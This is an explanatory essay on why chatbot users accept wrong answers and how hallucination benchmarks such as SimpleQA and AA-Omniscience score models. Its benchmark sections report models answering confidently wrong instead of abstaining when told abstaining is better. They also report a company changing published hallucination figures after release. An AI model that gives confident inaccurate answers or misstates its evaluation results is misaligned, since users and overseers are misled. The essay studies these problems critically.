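In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people automatically accept a claim as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) describe a typical experiment. Participants read statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. The researchers sometimes distracted them during the signal, and participants later tended to remember the false statements from those trials as true. On this view, a busy user could end up believing a false answer even though a correction appeared right below it.

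Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was, and that nothing follows from learning that it isn't a star. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with statements that are informative when false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Gilbert's result may therefore hold mainly for claims that people don't care about. Many questions to chatbots involve such claims, but people do care about the answer when they ask about their own medication.

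The communication researcher Timothy Levine makes a weaker claim in his truth-default theory. People presume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious, and this presumption serves them well because most communication is honest. It is also hard to overcome. In Levine's first experiment on detecting deception, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious leaned towards believing what they heard.

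The theory is about lies, and a chatbot's false birthday isn't a lie. That may make users less likely to abandon their default of belief, because people often become suspicious when they see what a speaker stands to gain. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, points out that a chatbot has no commission to earn or election to win, although the company behind it may have its own motives. One participant in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, took a potentially biased suggestion as "objective fact" with "no room for deception or manipulation". If Levine's theory extends to chatbots, such users should go on accepting answers until one visibly conflicts with something they know.

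### Automation bias

Engineers and psychologists found a similar problem in aircraft cockpits called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other available evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice even though other instruments contradict it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested this in a simulated flight task with 80 student volunteers. Half of them flew with an automated aid (Aviation Today, 2000), which monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only the instruments outperformed those with the aid. *Automation*, a report from the same line of research, attributes the omission errors to the aid itself rather than to general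 complacency, because people without it handled the same events better. But the aid modestly improved performance on events where it didn't fail, so whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails and how much those failures matter.

Experts are also susceptible. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong recommendations from a decision aid made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though perhaps only because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" expected cues that had never appeared.

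Pilots can usually find contrary evidence on a nearby instrument, but chatbot users often have to search for it, so a chatbot's errors should be harder to catch. The cockpit results also suggest that showing sources beside an answer won't be enough, since people can overlook evidence in plain view. Maynard thinks automation bias covers only part of the problem. Pilots know they are reading a machine's recommendation, whereas a chatbot's conversational manner may also lead users to trust it as they would a person.

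### What an assertion implies

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on cooperation. Among other things, listeners expect speakers not to say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. If someone asks a colleague for a birthday and she answers "14 March", the listener infers that she has some basis for that date, because otherwise she would have said she didn't know.

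A chatbot's "14 March" invites the same inference, but the model may have produced it only because the sentence needed a date. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because the fluency and helpfulness are real, but a language model can produce them without the knowledge and effort a person would need. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use hedges such as "probably" fairly consistently, while models likely do not. Readers can therefore infer less from a missing hedge in a model's answer than in a colleague's.

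This account implies that doubt expressed within an answer should work better than a general notice under the chat window, which doesn't question any specific claim. Research on repetition offers some indirect support. In an exploratory analysis by Ye and colleagues, qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that" reversed the illusory truth effect, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones (g = −0.57), though this estimate was based on only seven effect sizes.

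### The case that people are hard to fool

*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) argues on evolutionary grounds that people are not strongly gullible, contrary to a long tradition. Speakers' interests often differ from listeners', so if listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening did them no good. People still rely heavily on communication, so they must be reasonably good at deciding whom and what to believe. Sperber and colleagues call the mental mechanisms for this "epistemic vigilance". These mechanisms assess the source's competence and honesty, and whether a claim fits with the listener's existing beliefs.

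People can be vigilant and still trust a good deal. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people unconsciously watch each other's paths and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. They also raise a difficulty for default belief. If people examine claims only when circumstances call for it, they must recognize those circumstances, which already requires vigilance. Mercier has gathered evidence that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to persuade, which would be surprising if people were gullible.

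In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of chatbot conversation logs, Biswas and Lin (2026) found that users visibly checked or challenged 28.7% of the 368,644 answers that contained something to check and drew a relevant reply. The logs can't show whether users looked answers up elsewhere, or whether those who objected were right.

Vigilance may still be poorly suited to chatbots. Sperber and colleagues think its main purpose is to protect against dishonesty. They argue that other people are wrong no more often than we are, so relying on their competence would usually be worthwhile even without checking. A chatbot, by contrast, has no motive to lie, but its error rate varies enormously between topics. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, adds that confidence is informative in people because a confident speaker who is wrong loses reputation.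 Training can give a model the same confident manner without that accountability. Companies do have reputations to lose, but a single unnoticed error, such as a wrong birthday, rarely harms them.

Kubsch also suggests how fluency might weaken readers' vigilance. Readers quickly compare each claim with what they already know, but because closer checking takes effort, they do it only when their doubt passes some threshold. A confident, polished answer can keep doubt below that threshold even when something about the claim seems off.

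### When skipping a check is reasonable

Checking takes time, so accepting an unchecked answer can be a good bet. A check is worth making when

p × d × C > k

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d is the probability that the check would reveal the error, C is the cost of accepting the error, and k is the cost of the check. The examples below use invented figures, with p at 5% and d at 90%.

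| Question | Cost of an error (C) | Cost of checking (k) | Expected saving (p × d × C) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film's release date, out of curiosity | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.45 minutes | Skip |
| Opening hours before a long drive | 120 minutes | 2 minutes | 5.4 minutes | Check |
| The gist of a long contract | 600 minutes | 60 minutes | 27 minutes | Skip |
| A precedent for a court filing | 3,000 minutes | 10 minutes | 135 minutes | Check |

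The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little reasoning of one's own. This would be sensible for the film and even for the contract, since people can reasonably skip checking something important if the check takes enough time or money. *The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly argues that the cost of checking limits companies' use of AI more than the frequency of errors does.

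Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets the worker choose how long to check. Suppose finding an error takes κ minutes on average if there is one, repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes. The first minute of checking reveals an error with a probability of about p/κ and, if it does, saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if

p > κ/(c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. As long as the model's error rate is above the threshold, a worker who checks for the ideal length of time misses errors in about 0.85% of tasks, and a better model reduces the checking time but not the number of missed errors. Users who catch a smaller share of errors as models improve may therefore be responding sensibly.

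All this assumes that users know the error rate, but they mostly learn it from the errors they notice, and some errors look just like right answers. Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. A false answer cites the work-energy theorem and attributes the lost height to the negative work gravity does on the ball as it rises. The terminology is correct, but gravity returns that energy on the way down. The ball bounces lower because it loses energy when it deforms against the floor.

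If a user notices only one error in ten, a true error rate of 5% looks like 0.5%. The expected saving from checking the opening hours then appears to be 0.54 minutes instead of 5.4, so the user skips a worthwhile check. Even an accurate average can mislead, because a model that is wrong on 5% of all questions may be wrong on nearly every obscure birthday. Lijo calculates that it would take 352 checked, error-free drafts of the same kind to show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.85%, and few people keep records like that.

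Hard-to-spot errors also make checks less effective. If a quick check of the opening hours would catch only 10% of errors, it saves an expected 0.6 minutes but takes two. The user is then right to skip it, even though skipping it doesn't make the answer any more reliable.

The calculation also fails when other people bear the loss from an error. Suppose a mistake in a newsletter wastes 20 minutes of the writer's time and 1,000 minutes of the readers' time in total. A two-minute check saves the writer an expected 0.9 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so a self-interested writer skips it. The expected saving is 45.9 minutes if the readers' time is included. The writer isn't gullible, and training in critical thinking wouldn't change the decision, but making the writer answerable for the readers' losses might.

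### Predictions that separate the accounts

These explanations can all be partly true, since polished text could lower a user's estimate of the error rate and so change an otherwise sensible decision about whether to check. But they imply different ways to get users to check again.

| Account | Reward for accuracy | General warning | Visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect on other answers that read equally well |
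| Truth default | Little effect unless it arouses suspicion | Some suspicion, but a lean towards belief remains | Suspicion of the source |
| Automation bias | Little effect unless users feel responsible | Little effect | More cross-checking, at least for a while |
| Conversational assumption | Little effect | Little effect if answers stay unhedged | Doubt about whether other answers have a basis |
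| Reasonable bet | More checking, if a check is affordable | More checking if it raises the estimated error rate | More checking, in proportion to the new estimate |

Under nearly every account, users should check more after seeing an error, so an experiment that only shows them a mistake does little to distinguish the accounts. Experiments that pay people to be accurate are more informative, and the illusory truth effect persists in them. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between studies that warned participants about false statements and those that didn't. Asking people to judge whether each statement was true when they first saw it reduced the effect to g = 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fluency may therefore influence readers most when nobody has prompted them to consider whether a claim is true. However, most of the statements were trivia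 that participants couldn't look up, so the studies don't show whether a reward would lead a chatbot user to open another page.

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with a task when an AI offers them an answer. An experimenter could test this against the fluency account by making the answers easier to check while keeping their wording fixed. If users are weighing costs and benefits, they should check more, while the fluency account gives no reason to expect a change. A second experiment could tell users the error rate and vary only the polish of the prose, which should make no difference if they are weighing costs and benefits sensibly.

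Such experiments need to record more than whether people accept the answer. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates skepticism, verification and reliance, which can change independently. For example, a warning could make users doubt an answer but use it anyway because they have no time to check it.

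## Benchmarks: how often models answer wrongly instead of abstaining

Whether an answer is worth checking depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Users notice too few errors to estimate this themselves, but they can use benchmark results instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often questions with known answers, that testers give to many models to compare them. The scores are easy to misread because the same wrong answers can be reported as 12% or 57%, depending on the total used to calculate the percentage.

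### SimpleQA and its three grades

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, in 2024. Each question has a single short answer, such as a name or a date. A second language model compares each response with that answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions.

With three grades instead of two, testers can tell a model that declines from one that invents, but they still have to turn the grades into a ranking. One of SimpleQA's measures is the F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions the model attempted. It simplifies to

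F = 2 × correct / (1 + attempted)

where both quantities are shares of all questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and attempted 97.4%, for an F-score of 0.21. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and attempted only 36.8%, for an F-score of 0.23, so it overtakes the more accurate model.

The F-score still only weakly deters guessing, because a guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-5-mini would therefore score higher by guessing on any question it had more than a 12% chance of answering correctly. A direct penalty for wrong answers, which Wei and colleagues also suggested, deters guessing more strongly.

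### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience uses such a penalty. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

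An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. It tested them on models from several companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. It also revised or dropped questions with more than one possible answer. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

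Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, along with 600 that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong.

The models have no search tools. The original instructions tell them to give only the answer, without an explanation, and add that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A grading model then assigns one of four labels. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8:

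| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Not attempted |

A hedged guess counts as not attempted. The grader's instructions give the example of a model that answers that it does not know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment but offers two possible names, one of them right. This rule is close to Kim and colleagues' view that only confident errors are hallucinations.

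If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, and N is their total, the three measures are:

accuracy = c / N

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a) = i / (N − c)

The error rate, i / N, is not among them, but anyone can calculate it in two ways:

error rate = accuracy − net score / 100 = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

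Of these measures, only the hallucination rate excludes the questions the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, so it describes what the model does when it doesn't know the answer. Users can't tell from it how many wrong answers to expect.

### Why the denominator matters

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Out of 100 questions, it therefore gets about 79 right and 79 − 67 = 12 wrong, and it abstains or gives a partial answer on the other 9. Its error rate is about 12%, but its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it didn't get right, is about 57%. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

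Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a much lower hallucination rate. The ranking gives 4% for its medium setting, which limits how much the model reasons before it answers. At that rate, it would answer at most about 4 questions in 100 wrongly, even if it got none right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58%, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% for the high setting. The error rate at that setting is 11% of the remaining 42%, or just under 5% of all questions.

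The table also includes two other models from the same article. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and all the figures in the last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Wrong answers among right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 67 | 57% | 12% | 13% |
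| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 48 | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 54 | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 46 | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. The last column is probably the most useful for someone who already has an answer and wonders whether to believe it. It shows that about one in eight of Fable 5.2's answers is wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. That difference is real, but much smaller than their hallucination rates of 57% and 11% suggest.

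A model's hallucination rate can get worse while the model becomes more useful. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 9 questions in 100 that it now declines or only partly answers, it would still give 12 wrong answers. Those 12 would be its only responses that weren't fully right, so its hallucination rate would be 100%.

This quirk also affects Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy 10% of the weight and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. If Fable 5.2 learned one of those 9 answers, its accuracy would rise to 80% and its hallucination rate to 60%. The two measures' combined contribution to its index score would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00. The loss is tiny, but a model shouldn't lose points for learning a fact.

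Professional writers also mix up the denominators. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the model's correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the questions. The right denominator is the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions, which fits its net score of 13.

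### Which model suits which user

In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Few users would weigh them exactly that way, but they can substitute their own weights. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12L per 100 questions, and Carbon at its high setting scores 58 − 4.6L. The two scores are equal when L is about 2.8, or between 2.4 and 3.2 allowing for rounding.

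| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 53 | 46 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 | 42 |
| 10 | −41 | 12 | 27 |

Fable 5.2 therefore suits people who would lose little from an error or would find it quickly. A programmer who gets the wrong name for a function will usually see an error message as soon as the program runs. Carbon is better for someone who will act on the answer without checking it, and Argon is better still if errors would have very serious consequences. None of these error rates is low enough to skip checking a drug dose.

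The penalty should reflect only the errors that users don't catch. If a wrong answer loses 5 points but the user catches half of them with no loss, L is effectively 2.5, and Fable 5.2 scores slightly higher. The calculation also gives abstentions zero points, although an abstention can be useful if it sends someone to a better source.

Speed and price may matter more for simple questions. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that Fable 5.2 takes nearly four minutes to start its answer at its maximum setting. It costs $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $7.76 for Carbon at standard prices, although many of those tasks are far longer than a factual question. Carbon became publicly available on November 10, 2026. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that using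 it in Google's consumer app requires a subscription costing at least $99.99 a month in the United States. Many people who ask a chatbot for facts therefore use neither model.

### Progress since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, which means that it gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

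| Version | Leading model | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at launch in November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| 1, soon after launch | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| 1, later ranking | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| 1, after September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| 1.1, current ranking | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 |

The score of 13 comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the scores of 33 and 44 come from later rankings by Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis warns against directly comparing scores across the two versions. But removing the saturated questions lowered most models' scores, so it is unlikely to explain the jump from 44 to 67.

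Most of the progress seems to have come from models answering more questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly, which implies an error rate of about 31% and a hallucination rate of about 49%. Fable 5.2 has an error rate of only 12%, but its hallucination rate is, if anything, higher. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains, even though the instructions favour abstaining.

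Google's Carbon and Argon abstain on most of the questions they can't answer and still get about half or more of the whole set right, so answering wrongly instead of abstaining isn't inevitable. Their accuracy matters because a low hallucination rate is easy to achieve without it. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in one of the version 1 rankings, at 1%.

Among models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. GPT-5, at its high setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, and it got the better net score. These results fit Kalai and colleagues' view that developers can train for abstention separately, but they don't show which training methods made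 the difference.

### Supplied documents and long answers

AA-Omniscience tests what a model has retained from training. Other benchmarks test faithfulness to a supplied document. Their designers must decide whether to check answers only for the expected points or also for invented ones, and the choice can change the result.

GDP.pdf, a benchmark from Surge AI, has 100 professional tasks that draw on 4,592 pages of documents. It has 1,275 grading criteria, an average of about 13 per task. When Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark, a grading model checks each answer against the task's criteria but doesn't receive the documents. It can therefore detect that an expected figure is missing or wrong, but it is likely to miss an invented detail that no criterion mentions.

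The company's own test of office work, AA-Briefcase, has a similar gap. Under its rubric instructions, the grader must assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", but must not fail an item because the cited source is unavailable to check. A well-formed citation could therefore pass even if the source doesn't contain the cited material. Like human readers, graders can assess how a citation looks more easily than whether it is right.

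Two other benchmarks in 2026 check for false statements directly. Version 1.1 of Harvey LAB-AA sets 120 legal tasks and compares each finished document with the source files. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. MLCR-AA asks questions about long medical records, and an answer passes only if it is complete and contains no claim that contradicts the record. As worded, that rule doesn't cover additions, so an answer that listed an allergy the record never mentions might still pass.

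All-or-nothing scoring is severe for long documents. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, a memo with 50 claims has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no errors. Raising that to 95% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per claim. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why a model that does well on short questions can still produce many flawed reports.

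Other tests give partial credit for long answers by grading each claim separately. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into single facts and calculates the percentage that a reference source supports. A biography with 2 false claims out of 40 scores 95%, and one with 10 false claims scores 75%. All-or-nothing scoring would fail both. But a model can raise its score by writing less and including only facts it is less likely to get wrong.

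Monperrus (2026), a software researcher, tested 29 models on his own biography, so he could check their claims without a reference source. Several models, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made no false claims. Yet GPT-5 had an 81% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, and this gap is a good reason not to treat any such figure as a fixed property of a model. However, one person's biography is a very small sample, and a count of false claims doesn't distinguish a model that knew his career from one that offered few details.

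Monperrus also tested whether language models could detect the false claims. The best graders reached an F1 score of 0.93, which combines the share of hallucinations a grader finds with the share of its flags that are correct. If both shares were 93%, the grader would miss 7 of every 100 hallucinations, more than the number of wrong answers Carbon gives per 100 AA-Omniscience questions.

### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

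Companies also publish results from their own hallucination tests, and outsiders often can't check them. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement:

| Copy of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. Eastern time | 4.2% | 12.2% |
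| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, when Forlini's article appeared | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI had withdrawn the post shortly after publishing it, then republished it with several figures changed. It told Forlini that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the benchmark results. A spokesperson explained the changes by saying most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

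Noise of a few percentage points matters little for a score of 80%, but it is about as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate. How much of the change could be chance depends on the number of test questions. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 2.4 points, so they could easily differ by 2.2 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.8 points, and a gap of 2.2 would be surprising. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra doesn't give the number of questions.

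Both models' figures fell together and later returned to their exact starting values. This looks more like a switch between two sets of results than random variation, though OpenAI's explanation could also account for it. The changes are weak evidence of an attempt to mislead, because the correction restored the less flattering number and some of the other changes favoured Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common and suggested that companies report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

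Astra clearly outperformed its predecessor in every copy, but its absolute hallucination rate is much harder to interpret. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 50% for Astra at its maximum setting, twelve times OpenAI's figure. The two tests presumably differ in their questions and perhaps in their denominators, but without a description of OpenAI's test, nobody outside the company can say how much each difference contributes to the gap.

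### From test scores to everyday use

Fable 5.2's error rate should be lower on everyday questions, such as those about capital cities or cooking times, than the 12% it scored on AA-Omniscience. The benchmark's designers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested candidate questions on leading models to make sure the set was hard enough. But the questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries, so the error rate could be higher for someone asking in Swahili about Kenyan law.

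Another difference is that the models are tested without search tools, while many chatbots can look up facts they haven't retained. Search should help with obscure facts, but an answer based on search results can still be wrong, and audits of search products measure how often that happens.

Automated grading adds some errors. Jackson and colleagues originally used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives they tried. Artificial Analysis now uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The original grading instructions aren't entirely consistent. They require numbers to match to the last significant figure, but accept 1.75 metres for someone whose height is 1.73. They also reject "1.5" as a software version number when the reference answer is "1.5.0".

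Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2% of the questions in one mathematics test to 42% in another. These faults matter more as models improve. If 2 questions in 100 have a wrong reference answer, they matter little when a model gets 31 wrong, but they could account for a sixth of its errors when it gets 12 wrong.

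None of these tests includes a person who might believe the answer. In one of the grader's examples, the question is which Arkansas county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 case. A model answers Polk County, and the grader marks this wrong because it has the right answer, Faulkner County. Someone who asked a chatbot the same question would not have the right answer to check against, and might get a fluent paragraph about the case that made Polk County seem more credible. The benchmark counts one error whether that person would have looked up the case or copied the county into a brief.

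## Experiments: how often people accept a wrong AI answer

Researchers measure how many errors users catch by giving participants a chatbot that the researchers know will answer certain questions wrongly, then counting how many of those wrong answers the participants adopt. Better designs include a control condition without AI, because people also make many mistakes on their own.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

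Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments, in which 1,372 participants gave 9,593 answers. They adapted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind quickly is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

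In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone. Another 238 had ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle and could use it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way. Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 79.8% of the time if it was wrong and 92.7% of the time if it was right.

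The paper also reports a figure for all three experiments combined, including one with a time limit and one with payment for right answers. When participants asked the AI for an answer and it was wrong, they adopted it 73.2% of the time, compared with 79.8% in the narrower figure. They rejected the wrong answer in the other 26.8% of cases, which comprised 19.7% where they solved the puzzle and 7.1% where they still got it wrong.

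Neither figure shows how many people the chatbot misled, because someone who would have answered "10 cents" anyway still counts as having followed it. People without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts acceptance only when a person's own first answer differed from the AI's. Shaw and Nave didn't collect first answers, but their control group allows a rough estimate.

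Participants solved 45.8% of the puzzles without AI, but only 31.5% when they had access to a chatbot set to give wrong answers, a loss of 14.3 points. They opened the chat on 52.8% of those puzzles. Since the chatbot could mislead them only when they opened it, the loss on the puzzles where they used it was about 27 points (14.3/0.528). If they would otherwise have solved 45.8% of the puzzles where they used it, the chatbot eliminated about 59% of the correct answers they would have given. The true share is probably higher, because people are more likely to ask about puzzles they can't solve.

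Shaw and Nave interpret it as cognitive surrender when people adopt wrong answers, but they recorded what participants answered, not how hard participants thought. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Some of that increase was justified, since their average accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to about 51%. But participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than the others.

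### Rewards, feedback and time limits

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. When they asked the AI for help and it gave a wrong answer, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. Everyone also worked on one puzzle without AI as a control. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, including those for which participants didn't open the chat.

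| Experiment and condition | No AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Participants with the reward and feedback rejected wrong AI answers twice as often, but the table shows that they also did much better without AI. Wrong chatbot answers lowered their scores by about 19 points, compared with 12 points for the others. That difference could easily be chance because each person did only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that wrong answers did less harm. The reward and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles generally. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, since participants got either both or neither.

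In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy with and without AI. It didn't significantly change how well participants distinguished right advice from wrong, but it left them less time to work out an alternative. Under the limit, they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) mainly measured how often people declined to answer, which none of the experiments above counted. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely describe online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. A control group answered without AI, and everyone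 could answer "I don't know" or leave the space blank.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers from the same model. In the repeat, the shares were 44% and 3%.

The next three experiments added payment for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of the fourth experiment, which had 843 participants and repeated the payment rule at every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns.

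| Condition | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Without payment, access to the AI added 47 wrong answers per 100 questions. On balance, 30 of these replaced "I don't know" and 17 replaced right answers, so the AI led some people to get questions wrong that they would have got right without it. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, people without payment got 27.5% right on their own and 9.2% right with the AI available.

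Payment reversed roughly a third of the harm. When people could win or lose money, those with AI got 14% to 17% right, depending on the experiment, compared with 27% to 33% for those without it. The researchers had predicted that payment would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but none of the three experiments supported this. Payment had a similar, modest effect with and without AI.

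The payment rule works like the one-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for language models, so answering earns money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. At the rates in the table, paid participants with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without AI. Both groups could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

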